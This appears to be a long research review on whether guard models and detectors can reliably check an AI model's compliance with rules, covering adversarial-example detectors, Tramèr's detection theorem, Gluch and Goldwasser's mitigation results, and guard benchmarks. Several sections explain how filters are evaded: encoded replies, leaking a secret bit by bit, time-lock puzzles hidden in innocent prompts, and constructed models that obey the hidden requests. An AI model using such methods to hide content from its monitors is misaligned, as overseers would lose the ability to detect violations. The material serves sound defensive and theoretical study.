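In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment theorist John Wentworth disputes the general principle that checking is easier than generating. Wentworth argues that the belief comes from thinking about NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking is easier for those problems, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it is easier in general. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. It is easy to write one, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

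One reader replied that a checker rarely has to decide the hard cases. If it's unclear whether a program stops, the checker can reject it and ask for one that obviously does. For a language model, rejecting a reply amounts to abstaining. A guard that finds a long string of unexplained characters in a shop assistant's reply can block the reply without working out whether the string encodes a key. This works where compliant replies are usually plain, but it would block a lot of legitimate work in a coding assistant, where such strings are common.

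Wentworth answered that checking becomes hard when an adversary searches for the cases that fool the checker. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake. The other side conceded that it's harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software, but pointed out that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has identified it. Another participant objected that a checker who can confirm specific flaws still can't confirm that there are none.

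When a guard flags a reply and quotes the sentence that gives away the key, an engineer can confirm the leak in seconds. A reply that passes without an alarm comes with no such evidence. To certify that it doesn't leak the key, the guard would have to rule out every way the key could be disguised. A commenter on Wentworth's essay similarly observes that, even after reading a plan, it isn't easy to establish that it contains no hidden message.

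According to a more technical reply in the same discussion, for a fixed yes-or-no problem, checking a proposed proof need never be harder than finding one, because the checker can ignore the proof and run the procedure that finds proofs. Roughly the same holds for rules that permit only one correct response, because the judge can write that response itself and compare. But the judge is then only as good as a second attempt at the task, and if it is the same model, the attack that worked on the first attempt may work on the second.

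In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano holds a stronger view, that checking solutions is generally easy in some sense. If that view is right, people could safely delegate a great deal of work to AI. A guard could satisfy the weaker principle, that checking is easier than doing, and still be inadequate. It might catch most of the model's violations but miss enough for a patient attacker to find one.

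### Guards for arbitrary written rules

More recent tests directly address developers' rules. A guard model is a language model trained to label messages or replies as acceptable or not. Most guard models learn fixed categories of harm, such as violence and self-harm, which leave out much of what a business cares about. No standard category covers refunds, for example, but *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) mentions the case in which Air Canada was liable for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake.

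The paper introduces DynaBench, a benchmark in which every conversation has its own written policy. Some rules prohibit an action ("Do not give discounts") and others require one (give the address of the customer survey at the end of every conversation). The test set contains 543 conversations. The median policy has 10 rules and the longest has 91. The guard must decide whether the assistant broke any of them. The table gives F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for DynaBench and six conventional safety benchmarks.

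| Guard | Average F1, safety benchmarks | F1, DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (general model) | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini (general model) | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1 | 73.1 |

The specialised guards did well on the harms they had learned but very badly on unfamiliar rules, where general models not trained as guards beat them easily. One explanation, from *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard for text and images, is that guards with fixed categories often learn to associate surface patterns with labels, so they may not follow a new policy added to the prompt. *SingGuard* trains its guard on the same content under different policies, relabelling it for each one, so that a memorised association no longer gives the right answer.

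Hoover and colleagues found that training on varied policies helps a great deal. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 26.7 on DynaBench before further training, 33.3 after training on conventional safety data, and 75.4 after training on DynaBench's own data, which contained none of the rules in the test set. A score of 75.4 is still modest, since GPT-4's precision and recall on the simpler RuLES exchanges correspond to an F1 of 84, and a guard that flagged everything would score 67 on a set that was half violations.

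Long policies are one source of difficulty. Hoover and colleagues observe that general models judge best when they consider one rule at a time, and Qwen3's accuracy fell as policies grew from a single rule to more than 40. Part of this drop occurs because errors add up across rules. If a guard wrongly reports a breach of any given rule in 2% of compliant replies, and these errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of compliant replies under a 10-rule policy and 84% under a 91-rule policy.

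Models that write replies also do worse as the number of rules grows, as the stress test of system prompts showed. Unlike the writer, a judge can check each rule separately and combine the verdicts. This makes each question easier, but it multiplies the computation, and false alarms still accumulate.

A real judge can also improve a model's replies, as the perfect one did in RuLES. Hoover and colleagues had guards check the replies of Ministral-8B, a small model, on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions such as limits on length and format. When one guard, DynaGuard, found a violation, it explained the problem and Ministral tried again. This raised the share of correct replies from 57.3% to 63.8%. Three other guards did not raise that share.

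OpenAI released its own guards for written policies, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. These versions of its gpt-oss models read a policy and reason about it before they label anything. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the guard received several policies at once and scored a point only if it classified the text correctly under all of them. The larger guard did so for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built on and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. Because a single error loses the point, a guard that was right about each of ten policies 93% of the time would get a similar score if its errors were independent.

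OpenAI also reports that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform a guard that works from the policy alone. It adds that the guard's reasoning takes time and computation. For its internal version, OpenAI therefore uses smaller classifiers to decide what the guard should check, and sometimes lets the guard finish after the user has the reply, which is too late to protect a secret.

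The same report contains some of the most direct evidence on whether detecting broken rules and following rules are the same ability. OpenAI tested how well the guards follow rules themselves when used as ordinary chat models, a use it advises against. On several tests, they did worse than the models they were built on. When a system message forbade a certain phrase and users tried to extract it, the larger original model kept the rule in 91% of cases and the larger guard in 81%. For the smaller pair, the figures were 79% and 64%. But the larger guard was better than its original model at protecting a password in the system message and at keeping the system prompt secret. OpenAI says it doesn't know what caused the declines.

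A model can therefore become a better judge of rules while becoming worse at keeping some of them. This favours using separate models for the two jobs, but it also leaves the judge less able to resist some attacks. In a test where users tried to make the model say "access granted" against the system message, resistance fell from 78% to 73% in the larger model and from 64% to 51% in the smaller one. OpenAI considers this less important for guards because users aren't supposed to talk to them, but the text a guard classifies may come from those same users.

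## What has been proved about detecting attacks and withstanding them?

Researchers working on image classifiers had to choose between withstanding attacks and detecting them years before chatbot developers did. Early defences against adversarial examples, such as a picture of a panda altered so that the network labels it a gibbon, tried to make the network label the altered images correctly. Most of them failed, and by 2017 several groups had turned to detecting and rejecting the altered images, which looked easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors from seven papers and evaded them all.

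### Ten detectors of altered images

Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector.

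Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than people had believed against strong attacks, even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use. One of the ten, a small network that took the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of stronger ones. At the setting that caught 81%, it also flagged 28% of unaltered images.

The perfect-knowledge attacker searched for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector. The table gives results for four of the detectors. The last column shows how much the attacker had to change the image, first without the detector and then with it, measured as the straight-line distance between the old and new pixel values.

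| Detector | Images | Caught when the attack ignored the detector | Success of the adapted attack | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" label | Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 100% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | Handwritten digits | 98% | 100% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Small colour photos | 81% | Complete | 0.169 → 0.227 |
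| Disagreement among randomised copies of the classifier | Handwritten digits | 75% | 98% | 2.05 → 3.68 |

Hiding the retrained classifier's parameters didn't help much. When Carlini and Wagner limited the attacker to half of the training data and a self-made copy of the classifier, 98% of the attacks developed on the copy also worked on the original.

Some of the detectors relied on a quirk of the data. One used a statistical pattern that clearly separated altered digits from natural ones, but the pattern came from the edges of the images, where natural digits almost always have blank pixels and the usual attacks left faint marks. An attacker could avoid the detector by leaving the edges alone, and the pattern didn't exist in colour photos. Another detector flagged images that looked untypical of their label, but 80% of the time an altered colour photo looked more typical than the original.

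The detector based on randomised copies was the hardest to evade. When Carlini and Wagner first adapted an attack to it, the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced the attack's poor result to a badly chosen search objective, replaced that objective, and then succeeded 98% of the time. On colour photos the attacker had to change the image about five times as much as before, although people still couldn't see the change. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly good defence.

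The least effective detectors were themselves neural networks. An attacker who can fool one network can usually fool two at once, which is a bad sign for guard models that monitor other models.

### Tramèr's theorem

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier. This is a more general reason to doubt detectors than the ten failures, which don't show that an eleventh detector must fail too.

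The proof concerns inputs $x$ that each have one correct label $y$, and a metric $d$ that measures the distance between inputs. A metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The attacker receives a random example and may move it by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. The *robust risk* of a classifier $f$ is the probability that some permitted move makes it give a wrong label:

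$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f)=\Pr\big[\exists\,\hat x:\; d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon \text{ and } f(\hat x)\neq y\big].$$

A detector, in Tramèr's sense, is a classifier that can also output $\bot$, which means that it rejects the input. Rejecting an altered input counts as a success, but rejecting an unaltered one counts as a failure:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f)=\Pr\big[f(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ \exists\,\hat x:\; d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon \text{ and } f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\big].$$

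The condition on unaltered inputs rules out a detector that rejects everything.

The theorem states that if a detector has a robust risk of $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$, one can build from it a classifier that never rejects and has a robust risk of at most $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$. The new classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered inputs. It works as follows on an input $\hat x$:

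1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector doesn't reject, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

To see why this works, take an example $x$ on which the detector succeeds at distance $\epsilon$, and let the attacker move it to some $\hat x$ at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If the detector labels $\hat x$, the label is right, since $\hat x$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector labels $x$ correctly. The search may find a different input $x'$ instead, but

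$$d(x,x')\;\le\; d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\;\le\;\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon .$$

So $x'$ is also within the distance at which the detector never gives a wrong label. Since the detector didn't reject $x'$, it must have labelled it correctly. The new classifier can therefore fail at $\epsilon/2$ only on examples where the detector fails at $\epsilon$.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits of 000, the receiver gets a message such as 010 or 110 and knows that something went wrong. To correct the error, the receiver picks the nearest valid message, which turns 010 back into 000 but turns 110 into 111. The code can therefore detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one. In the theorem, natural images correspond to the valid messages and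 the attacker's changes to the noise.

The theorem also has a converse. One can turn a classifier with a robust risk of $\beta$ at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector with a robust risk of at most $\beta$ at $\epsilon$. The detector labels $\hat x$ with the classifier, then searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for any input that the classifier labels differently, and rejects $\hat x$ if it finds one. Suppose the detector accepts an altered input $\hat x$ with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, including the point halfway between $\hat x$ and the original input $x$. That point is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so the classifier wasn't robust on $x$. The detector also rejects unaltered inputs near the border between two labels, so its accuracy on ordinary inputs may be no better than the classifier's accuracy under attack.

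Together, the two results show that a defender who may reject can withstand changes twice as large as one who must always answer, but in principle no larger.

### Testing the claims for published detectors

The search in Tramèr's construction would take far too long to build a working classifier, but it needs no more training data than the original detector. Tramèr argues that data, not computing power, limits the robustness of image classifiers. Standard training against attacks already reaches 100% robustness on the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos, but does much worse on new images. If Tramèr is right, a slow classifier far more robust than any known one would be nearly as surprising as a fast one, and so would a detector whose existence implies such a classifier.

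The theorem gives a quick way to check a claim about a detector. Tramèr converted the published results of 14 detectors into robust accuracies and compared each with the best known classifier at half the distance. One detector, by Miller and colleagues, had a claimed robust accuracy of at least 75% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2.9. By the theorem, it would yield a classifier with the same robust accuracy for changes of up to 1.45, where the best classifier of the time achieved 30%.

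The claims made for 12 of the 14 detectors implied an improvement on the best classifiers, often a very large one, but none of their papers mentioned it. The theorem doesn't show whether the improvements were real or the detectors were weaker than claimed, but other researchers later broke many of the detectors with stronger attacks.

The figures were usually inflated because the inventors had tested only fixed attacks, but testing with adaptive attacks isn't always enough. Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector against attacks adapted to it. On CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 4, it had an ordinary error rate of 5%, missed at most 19% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 20% of ordinary images. Even if these errors never overlap, that leaves a robust accuracy of $100-5-19-20=56\%$, while the best classifier reached 10% at a distance of 2. On handwritten digits, the same researchers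 claimed success against changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker who can make changes that large can turn a 3 into an 8, so the attack they used in their test was almost certainly too weak.

For defences whose robustness can be proved mathematically, the results fit the theorem closely. In Tramèr's comparison, where distance means the largest change to any single pixel, the best certified classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%.

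### Why the theorem doesn't carry over to rules in text

A chat assistant differs from an image classifier in several ways that matter to the proof, so the proof does not establish that, for a chat assistant, detecting a broken rule is about as hard as keeping it.

Tramèr's attacker starts from an ordinary image and can change it only within a fixed distance, whereas a hostile user can write any message. If the distance between messages were the number of words that differ, which satisfies the triangle inequality, the theorem would apply to a yes-or-no question about the message, such as whether it asks for the key, as long as the permitted changes don't alter the right answer. It would be somewhat relevant to attackers who add a short string to a fixed request, but not to an attacker who turns the request into a story. The theorem also doesn't cover some attacks on images. When an attacker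 puts a patch on part of a picture, the natural measure of the change is the size of the patch, which Tramèr notes isn't a metric.

The theorem also requires the original input and everything near it to have the same correct label. In the Authentication scenario, a right and a wrong password may differ by one letter and require opposite replies. If the detector rejected a mistyped password, Tramèr's construction would search the nearby messages, might find the correct password among them, and would then reveal the secret. The detector in the converse rejects an input whenever a neighbouring one leads to a different reply. A model may decline a question in thousands of acceptable ways, and its wording often changes when the question changes slightly, so this detector would reject almost everything.

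The search can also take an impractical amount of computation. For a message of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, about $10^{29}$ messages differ from it in exactly five places. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast detector where no fast classifier is robust. Tramèr notes that proofs that robust classification takes too much computation don't extend to detection, though proofs that it takes too much data do.

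### Detection and mitigation without a distance

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) removed most of these restrictions. The attacker may submit any input, however far from an ordinary one. An input may have many valid answers and, as in cryptography, all parties have limited computing power.

One model of defence is a game of three rounds. The defender trains a model $f$ and gives it to the attacker, but keeps some information private. The attacker studies $f$ and sends an input $x$. The defender then responds and sets a flag $b$ to 1 if the input looks suspicious and 0 otherwise. Both can draw examples from the same ordinary source, but the defender draws many more during training than the attacker does.

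In a *defence by detection*, the defender must answer with $f(x)$, the output of the model that the attacker has already studied, and can only add the flag. In a *defence by mitigation*, the defender may compute a new answer $y$ after seeing the input, and may still raise the flag instead. For a single input, the requirements are

$$\text{detection:}\quad \Pr[\,f(x)\text{ is valid or } b=1\,]\ge 1-\delta,$$

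$$\text{mitigation:}\quad \Pr[\,y\text{ is valid or } b=1\,]\ge 1-\delta,$$

against every attacker with limited computing power. In both cases $f$ must also have a low error rate $\epsilon$ on ordinary inputs, and the defender must leave ordinary inputs unflagged with probability at least $1-\delta$. This notion of detection is close to the abstention guarantee of Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, with the addition of limits on computation.

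Any defence by detection is also a defence by mitigation, since the defender can set $y=f(x)$ and keep the same flag. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that the reverse holds for classification, where each input has exactly one valid answer. A detector can run the mitigation procedure to obtain $y$ and $b$, and flag the input if $b=1$ or $y\neq f(x)$.

Suppose $f(x)$ is wrong but the new detector does not flag it. Then $b=0$ and $y=f(x)$, so the mitigation procedure gave a wrong answer without a flag, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The probability that $f(x)$ is wrong and the detector misses it is therefore also at most $\delta$.

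The detector must also rarely flag ordinary inputs. Suppose that $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 1%. The model is wrong on an ordinary input at most 2% of the time, including a 1% chance that training went badly. The mitigation procedure flags an ordinary input at most 1% of the time and gives an unflagged wrong answer at most 1% of the time. If none of this happens, both answers are right and therefore identical. So the new detector flags at most 4% of ordinary inputs.

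Unlike Tramèr's construction, this one is efficient. The detector just runs two procedures and compares their outputs.

The proof does not work when an input has several valid answers, because two different answers can both be right. If a shopper asks for a poem about shoes, the model and the mitigation procedure will write different poems, and the detector will raise a false alarm. Checking whether $f(x)$ is valid, instead of comparing it with $y$, would avoid these false alarms, but the defender in this game has only seen examples of valid answers and may have no procedure for testing a new one.

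### A task that mitigation can defend and detection can't

When one proof fails, another might still succeed, so Gluch and Goldwasser constructed an artificial generative task for which mitigation works but detection is provably impossible.

Every input has a *level*, a number that measures how hard it is. A valid answer to an input of level $k$ is another input, of level at least $k+\sqrt{k}$ (rounded down). Producing an input of level $k$ requires $k$ distinct digital signatures, which come only from examples. Someone with more examples can therefore reach higher levels. Half of the ordinary inputs are readable, and the other half are encrypted to hide their level.

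The attacker gives the model an easy input, then repeatedly feeds the model's answer back to it as the next input. Each valid answer makes a harder input than the one before. Eventually the attacker reaches an input that the model can't answer validly, because it would need more signatures than it saw in training. The attacker encrypts this input and submits it. The defender can't tell it apart from an ordinary encrypted input, so any detector that flagged it would also flag ordinary ones.

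A defender who can compute a new answer avoids this problem by collecting a few more examples after the input arrives. Suppose, as in the full construction, that training uses 10,000 examples and the defender keeps 2,500 signatures from them. The model can then answer up to level 2,500, which an attacker can reach in about 100 rounds of the chain. A valid answer to an input of level 2,500 must have level at least $2{,}500+\sqrt{2{,}500}=2{,}550$. The defender collects 50 new signatures, combines them with the old ones, and gives an answer at level 2,550. The defender doesn't need to know the input's level, because this answer is valid for every input the attacker could have made.

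The defender gains an advantage by withholding the stronger answer until the attacker has committed to an input. Training a better model from the start wouldn't help, because the attacker could use that model to climb higher before getting stuck, with the same result.

Comparing the model's answer with the mitigation procedure's, as in the proof for classification, wouldn't help either. On an easy input, the model may give an answer of level 50 and the mitigation procedure one of level 2,550, and both are valid. On encrypted inputs, the defender can't tell whether the level of the model's answer is high enough.

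In general, if training uses $K$ examples, mitigation needs only on the order of $\sqrt K$ more, and it works against attackers who have far fewer than $K$. Detection fails even if the detector may use many more examples than the training did and the attacker has only a handful. The theorem depends on three cryptographic assumptions:

- *Strongly unforgeable signatures* exist. Nobody can produce a new signature without the signing key, even on a message for which they already hold other signatures.
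- *Publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs* exist. These are short proofs that someone knows certain data, which anyone can check and which don't reveal the data. An input can thus prove its level without giving its signatures away.
- *Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption* exists. It lets people compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, so that the model can answer inputs it can't read. It also ties each decryption key to an identity, and this lets the attacker decrypt and check the answers to its own encrypted inputs.

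Cryptographers have constructed versions of all three under various assumptions. It is harder to tell whether anything a chat assistant does resembles this task. The theorem rules out only a general method for turning mitigation into detection, so a method might still exist for a particular set of rules.

### The later revision

The paper's revision, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, replaces the two kinds of defence with three notions. An *adversarial defence* fixes its model and its rule for flagging before the attacker chooses an input. An *active adversarial defence* may also compute a new answer afterwards. A *transferable attack* is a way of producing inputs that every defender with limited resources answers badly and can't distinguish from ordinary inputs.

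The revision also loosens the standard for flagging. The original version required the defender to flag any input the model answered wrongly. Now a defence also succeeds if it flags an attacker's inputs at a different rate from ordinary ones, however many ordinary inputs it flags. This makes the impossibility results stronger, because they rule out even such a weak signal, but it makes the positive results less useful to a company that has to decide about single messages.

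For classification, the revision proves that if the stronger party has resources $S$ and the weaker one about $\sqrt S$, every learnable task has either an attack that fools every weaker defender or a defence that handles every weaker attacker. The proof treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game and analyses which side wins when both use their best strategies. Like the original proof, it then flags disagreements between two classifiers, so it requires a single correct label.

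For some tasks, a defender can neither detect an attack nor mitigate it, even with extra time. In one example, each ordinary input contains a readable bit and an encrypted copy of it, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. A model that outputs the readable bit is always right on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose the two bits independently. Without the decryption key, no defender can label the attacker's inputs noticeably better than a coin flip would, or notice that anything is wrong with them. The proof needs only ordinary public-key encryption.

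For generative tasks, the revision keeps the separation based on signatures and adds one based on computation. In the new task, reaching a higher level takes more steps of a calculation that parallel computing can't speed up. Any model produced with a training budget of $S$ will fail on some input that an attacker can find and disguise. A defender who waits for the input can give a valid answer by continuing the calculation from where the attacker stopped, which takes only about $\sqrt S$ more steps. The revision concludes that computation after the input arrives can provide robustness that no fixed model has. It also proves that when the gap in resources is below a certain size, this task admits neither a transferable attack nor a defence fixed in advance, so the division for classification doesn't extend to it. For classification, an active defence can always be converted into a fixed one,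 with moderate overhead, by the same method of flagging disagreements.

The defender in the theorem performs a separate calculation with a proof attached and doesn't use the trained model at all, so the result doesn't directly apply to reasoning models, which spend more computation on harder questions. The revision's survey of earlier work cites Zaremba and colleagues (2025), who report that such models resist many kinds of attack better when they reason for longer, with exceptions where the policy is ambiguous or the attacker can divert the reasoning. According to the same survey, Croce and colleagues (2022) tested several image-classifier defences that adapt to each input as it arrives. Against adaptive attacks, none of them improved on ordinary defences, and all of them needed more computation.

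### Consequences for the 2023 conjecture

Mu and colleagues suggested that a violation may show inside the model because it is targeted, but a target alone isn't enough to expose an attack. Carlini and Wagner used only targeted attacks, in which the attacker chose the wrong label in advance, and these still got past a detector that read the classifier's inner layers. The comparison is imperfect because their attackers chose among ten labels that the classifier also gives to ordinary images, whereas no legitimate answer from a bank's assistant would contain an access code that its rules forbid it to print. If the conjecture holds, this difference in outputs is probably the reason.

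Tramèr's theorem matters most when the detector has to make a difficult judgment, such as whether a conversation is an attempt to extract the key. Letting the detector answer "unsure", and blocking those conversations, at most doubles the size of change it can withstand against small alterations. A string comparison that looks for the exact key in a reply will find it however the user words the message, so there is no fragile classifier for the theorem to apply to.

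Gluch and Goldwasser's detector receives the whole model, so it could use any efficient probe of the model's internal state, and it still fails on their task. This does not refute the conjecture outright, because the model in that task fails for lack of the signatures it needs for a good enough answer, which is more like breaking an affirmative rule than revealing something forbidden. The impossibility also depends on the defender being unable to check the model's answers. Where a reliable check exists, the defender can run the model, check the draft and raise the flag if the draft fails, so the separation disappears.

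A guard may have no such check for a rule against revealing the key in any form. If a reply contains the key in a code that only the user can read, the guard is in nearly the same position as the defender who faces an encrypted answer. None of these theorems shows that such cases are common for a chat assistant's rules. Other proofs, about filters weaker than the model they guard, address coded replies more directly.

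In the original game, the defender also succeeds by flagging a hostile input, even if no one then gets a valid answer. So even a defence that is perfect by this standard protects only the rules that a model can keep by refusing to answer.

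## How strong must a detector be compared with the model it guards?

A few lines of code can enforce some rules perfectly. If a bank forbids its assistant from printing "Open Sesame", a program can search each reply for those characters before the user sees it. The search takes almost no computation, however large the model is, and nothing the user writes changes how it works.

### Exact text and the information it carries

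RuLES searches for an exact string, so it lets "open sesame" through. This is correct if the rule forbids printing that exact string, but wrong if it forbids letting the user learn the password.

A developer can make the search less literal. For affirmative rules, Mu and colleagues usually strip punctuation and spaces before comparing text, and they accept "thank you." where the rule requires "Thank you!". A similar step would catch the password in lower case but still miss a translation, a riddle or a code. Looser matching also causes more false alarms. If the password were just "sesame", a recipe assistant could no longer mention sesame seeds.

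Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call a check for patterns in the text *syntactic* and a check of its meaning *semantic*. They prove a limit on semantic checks of a model's output. Let $\Sigma^n$ be the set of all strings of up to $n$ tokens, and $P$ the set that the guard permits. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any encoding the user describes.
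- If a reply is forbidden, an encoded version is also forbidden when the user can decode it.
- The guard sees only the reply and doesn't know which encodings the user can decode.

Under these assumptions, $P$ is either empty or all of $\Sigma^n$, so the guard must forbid everything or permit everything. Suppose it permits "We open at nine" and forbids a sentence that gives away the password. Some encoding turns the forbidden sentence into "We open at nine". A user who knows that encoding would decode the harmless sentence and get the password, so the guard must forbid it too. The same argument applies to every other permitted reply.

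The third assumption matters most in practice. A guard that also reads the user's messages would often find the instructions for the encoding there, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover such a guard. They argue that it would face a different difficulty, because the instructions can amount to a computer program. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but predicting what hostile code will do is still hard, as antivirus companies have found. A guard can avoid some of this difficulty by blocking any conversation that contains instructions it can't follow.

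Users can also obtain forbidden output by combining permitted replies. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a user who requests several functions in separate conversations, each harmless on its own, and then assembles them into a malicious program. Even if a guard permits only two replies, such as "yes" and "no", a model that follows instructions well enough could still reveal a secret one bit at a time. A six-digit access code has a million possible values, so 20 such answers would be enough. No check on single replies can prevent this, whether it examines their text or their meaning.

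The method has limits, according to the same paper. The attacker must know how the pieces fit together, and some pieces, such as the letters of the alphabet, don't help anyone write a dangerous document. A developer could also restrict the model to inputs and outputs approved in advance, but the model would then be little more than a large lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security and controlling what data and tools the model can access, since no series of questions can extract an access code the model never received.

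### Filters that are faster than the model

Most guard models are much smaller than the models they protect, because a guard that runs on every message adds cost and delay. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study how an attacker could exploit that difference in computing power. They use *time-lock puzzles* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996), which hide a message that anyone can read, but only after a set amount of computation.

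The original version starts with a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. The solution is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large primes. As far as anyone knows, a person who has only $n$ must do the squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help. The puzzle's creator knows $p$ and $q$, and can therefore replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. As a toy example, take $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. The exponent is $2^{10}=1{,}024$, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60. The solution is $2^4=16$, the same number that ten squarings would give. With primes hundreds of digits long and a $t$ of one billion, the creator needs a few thousand multiplications and everyone else needs a billion.

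An attacker can encrypt a forbidden request with the solution to a puzzle as the key. A prompt full of random-looking digits would look suspicious, so Ball and colleagues hide the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt, such as a request for a poem. A language model writes this prompt. It would normally use random numbers to choose among possible next words, but here it uses the puzzle and the encrypted request instead. The recipient can work backwards from the words to the numbers, solve the puzzle and decrypt the request.

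The theorem applies to any source of innocent prompts varied enough to hide a puzzle. For every such source, there is a model that behaves normally on almost all innocent prompts but produces harmful output on prompts written in a certain way. No filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish those prompts from innocent ones.

The theorem covers filters that are "much faster" than the model, which means that if the model takes on the order of $t$ steps per token, the filter takes far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, for some fixed $\varepsilon$ below 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the filter would have to take fewer than a million. A guard with a tenth of the model's computing power falls outside the theorem. The 2026 conference version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) cites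 Llama Guard 4, with about 12 billion parameters, as evidence that real guards are far weaker than models such as GPT-5. That gap is large, but the comparison doesn't establish that it is the kind of gap the proof needs.

The theorem also requires a model that looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses that look artificial on paper have led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. They are also concerned with outside auditors, who may have to filter a model without access to its parameters. If even one model defeats all fast filters, an auditor can't have a guarantee that covers every possible model.

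A bank that uses a well-known model needs a guarantee only for that model. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by co-author Greg Gluch, that the theorem does not show that any given deployed model can be jailbroken. The harmful model in the proof is a newly built wrapper around an honest one. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the theorem.

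Still, ordinary models can decode simple codes, although nobody built them to obey hidden requests. Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through Llama Guard 2, a guard with 8 billion parameters. It let through 34% of them in plain text and 66% to 88% when they were encoded, depending on the code. Quanta Magazine describes related work in which encoded requests obtained forbidden information from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. These attacks are less subtle than the one in the theorem, because the encoded text is visible. A guard could reject anything it can't read, but it would then turn away some people with innocent puzzles or unusual file formats.

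### Can judgement be separated from intelligence?

A second theorem by Ball and colleagues shows that a stronger filter doesn't always help, even if it reads both the prompt and the reply. For any ordinary model whose replies are varied enough, they construct a second model and a measure of harm. The second model's replies are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's replies, even if the filter has more computing power than either model. The proof hides the harm in a puzzle inside the reply that only someone outside the system has enough time to solve. The paper's more realistic example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

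From these results, Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's judgement can't be separated from its intelligence, so adding a filter to an untrusted model can't make it safe. At the end of the 2026 version, they call on developers to use at least as much computation for safety as for capability and to give filters access to the model's internals. The theorems only partly support these recommendations. The first shows that very weak filters can fail, but not that filters as strong as the model succeed. The second applies even to filters stronger than the model.

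The conclusion also fails for rules whose violation is easy to verify. Suppose a hidden request tells the model from the first theorem to print "Open Sesame". The filter on the prompt would miss the request, but a string search on the reply would block the password. That search takes only a few lines of code and works equally well on a model of any size. Similarly, a company can require all code from its assistant to pass a set of automated tests. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are "trivial to construct" when harm is easy to recognise. Their conclusion is much more plausible for rules about information, advice or long-term consequences.

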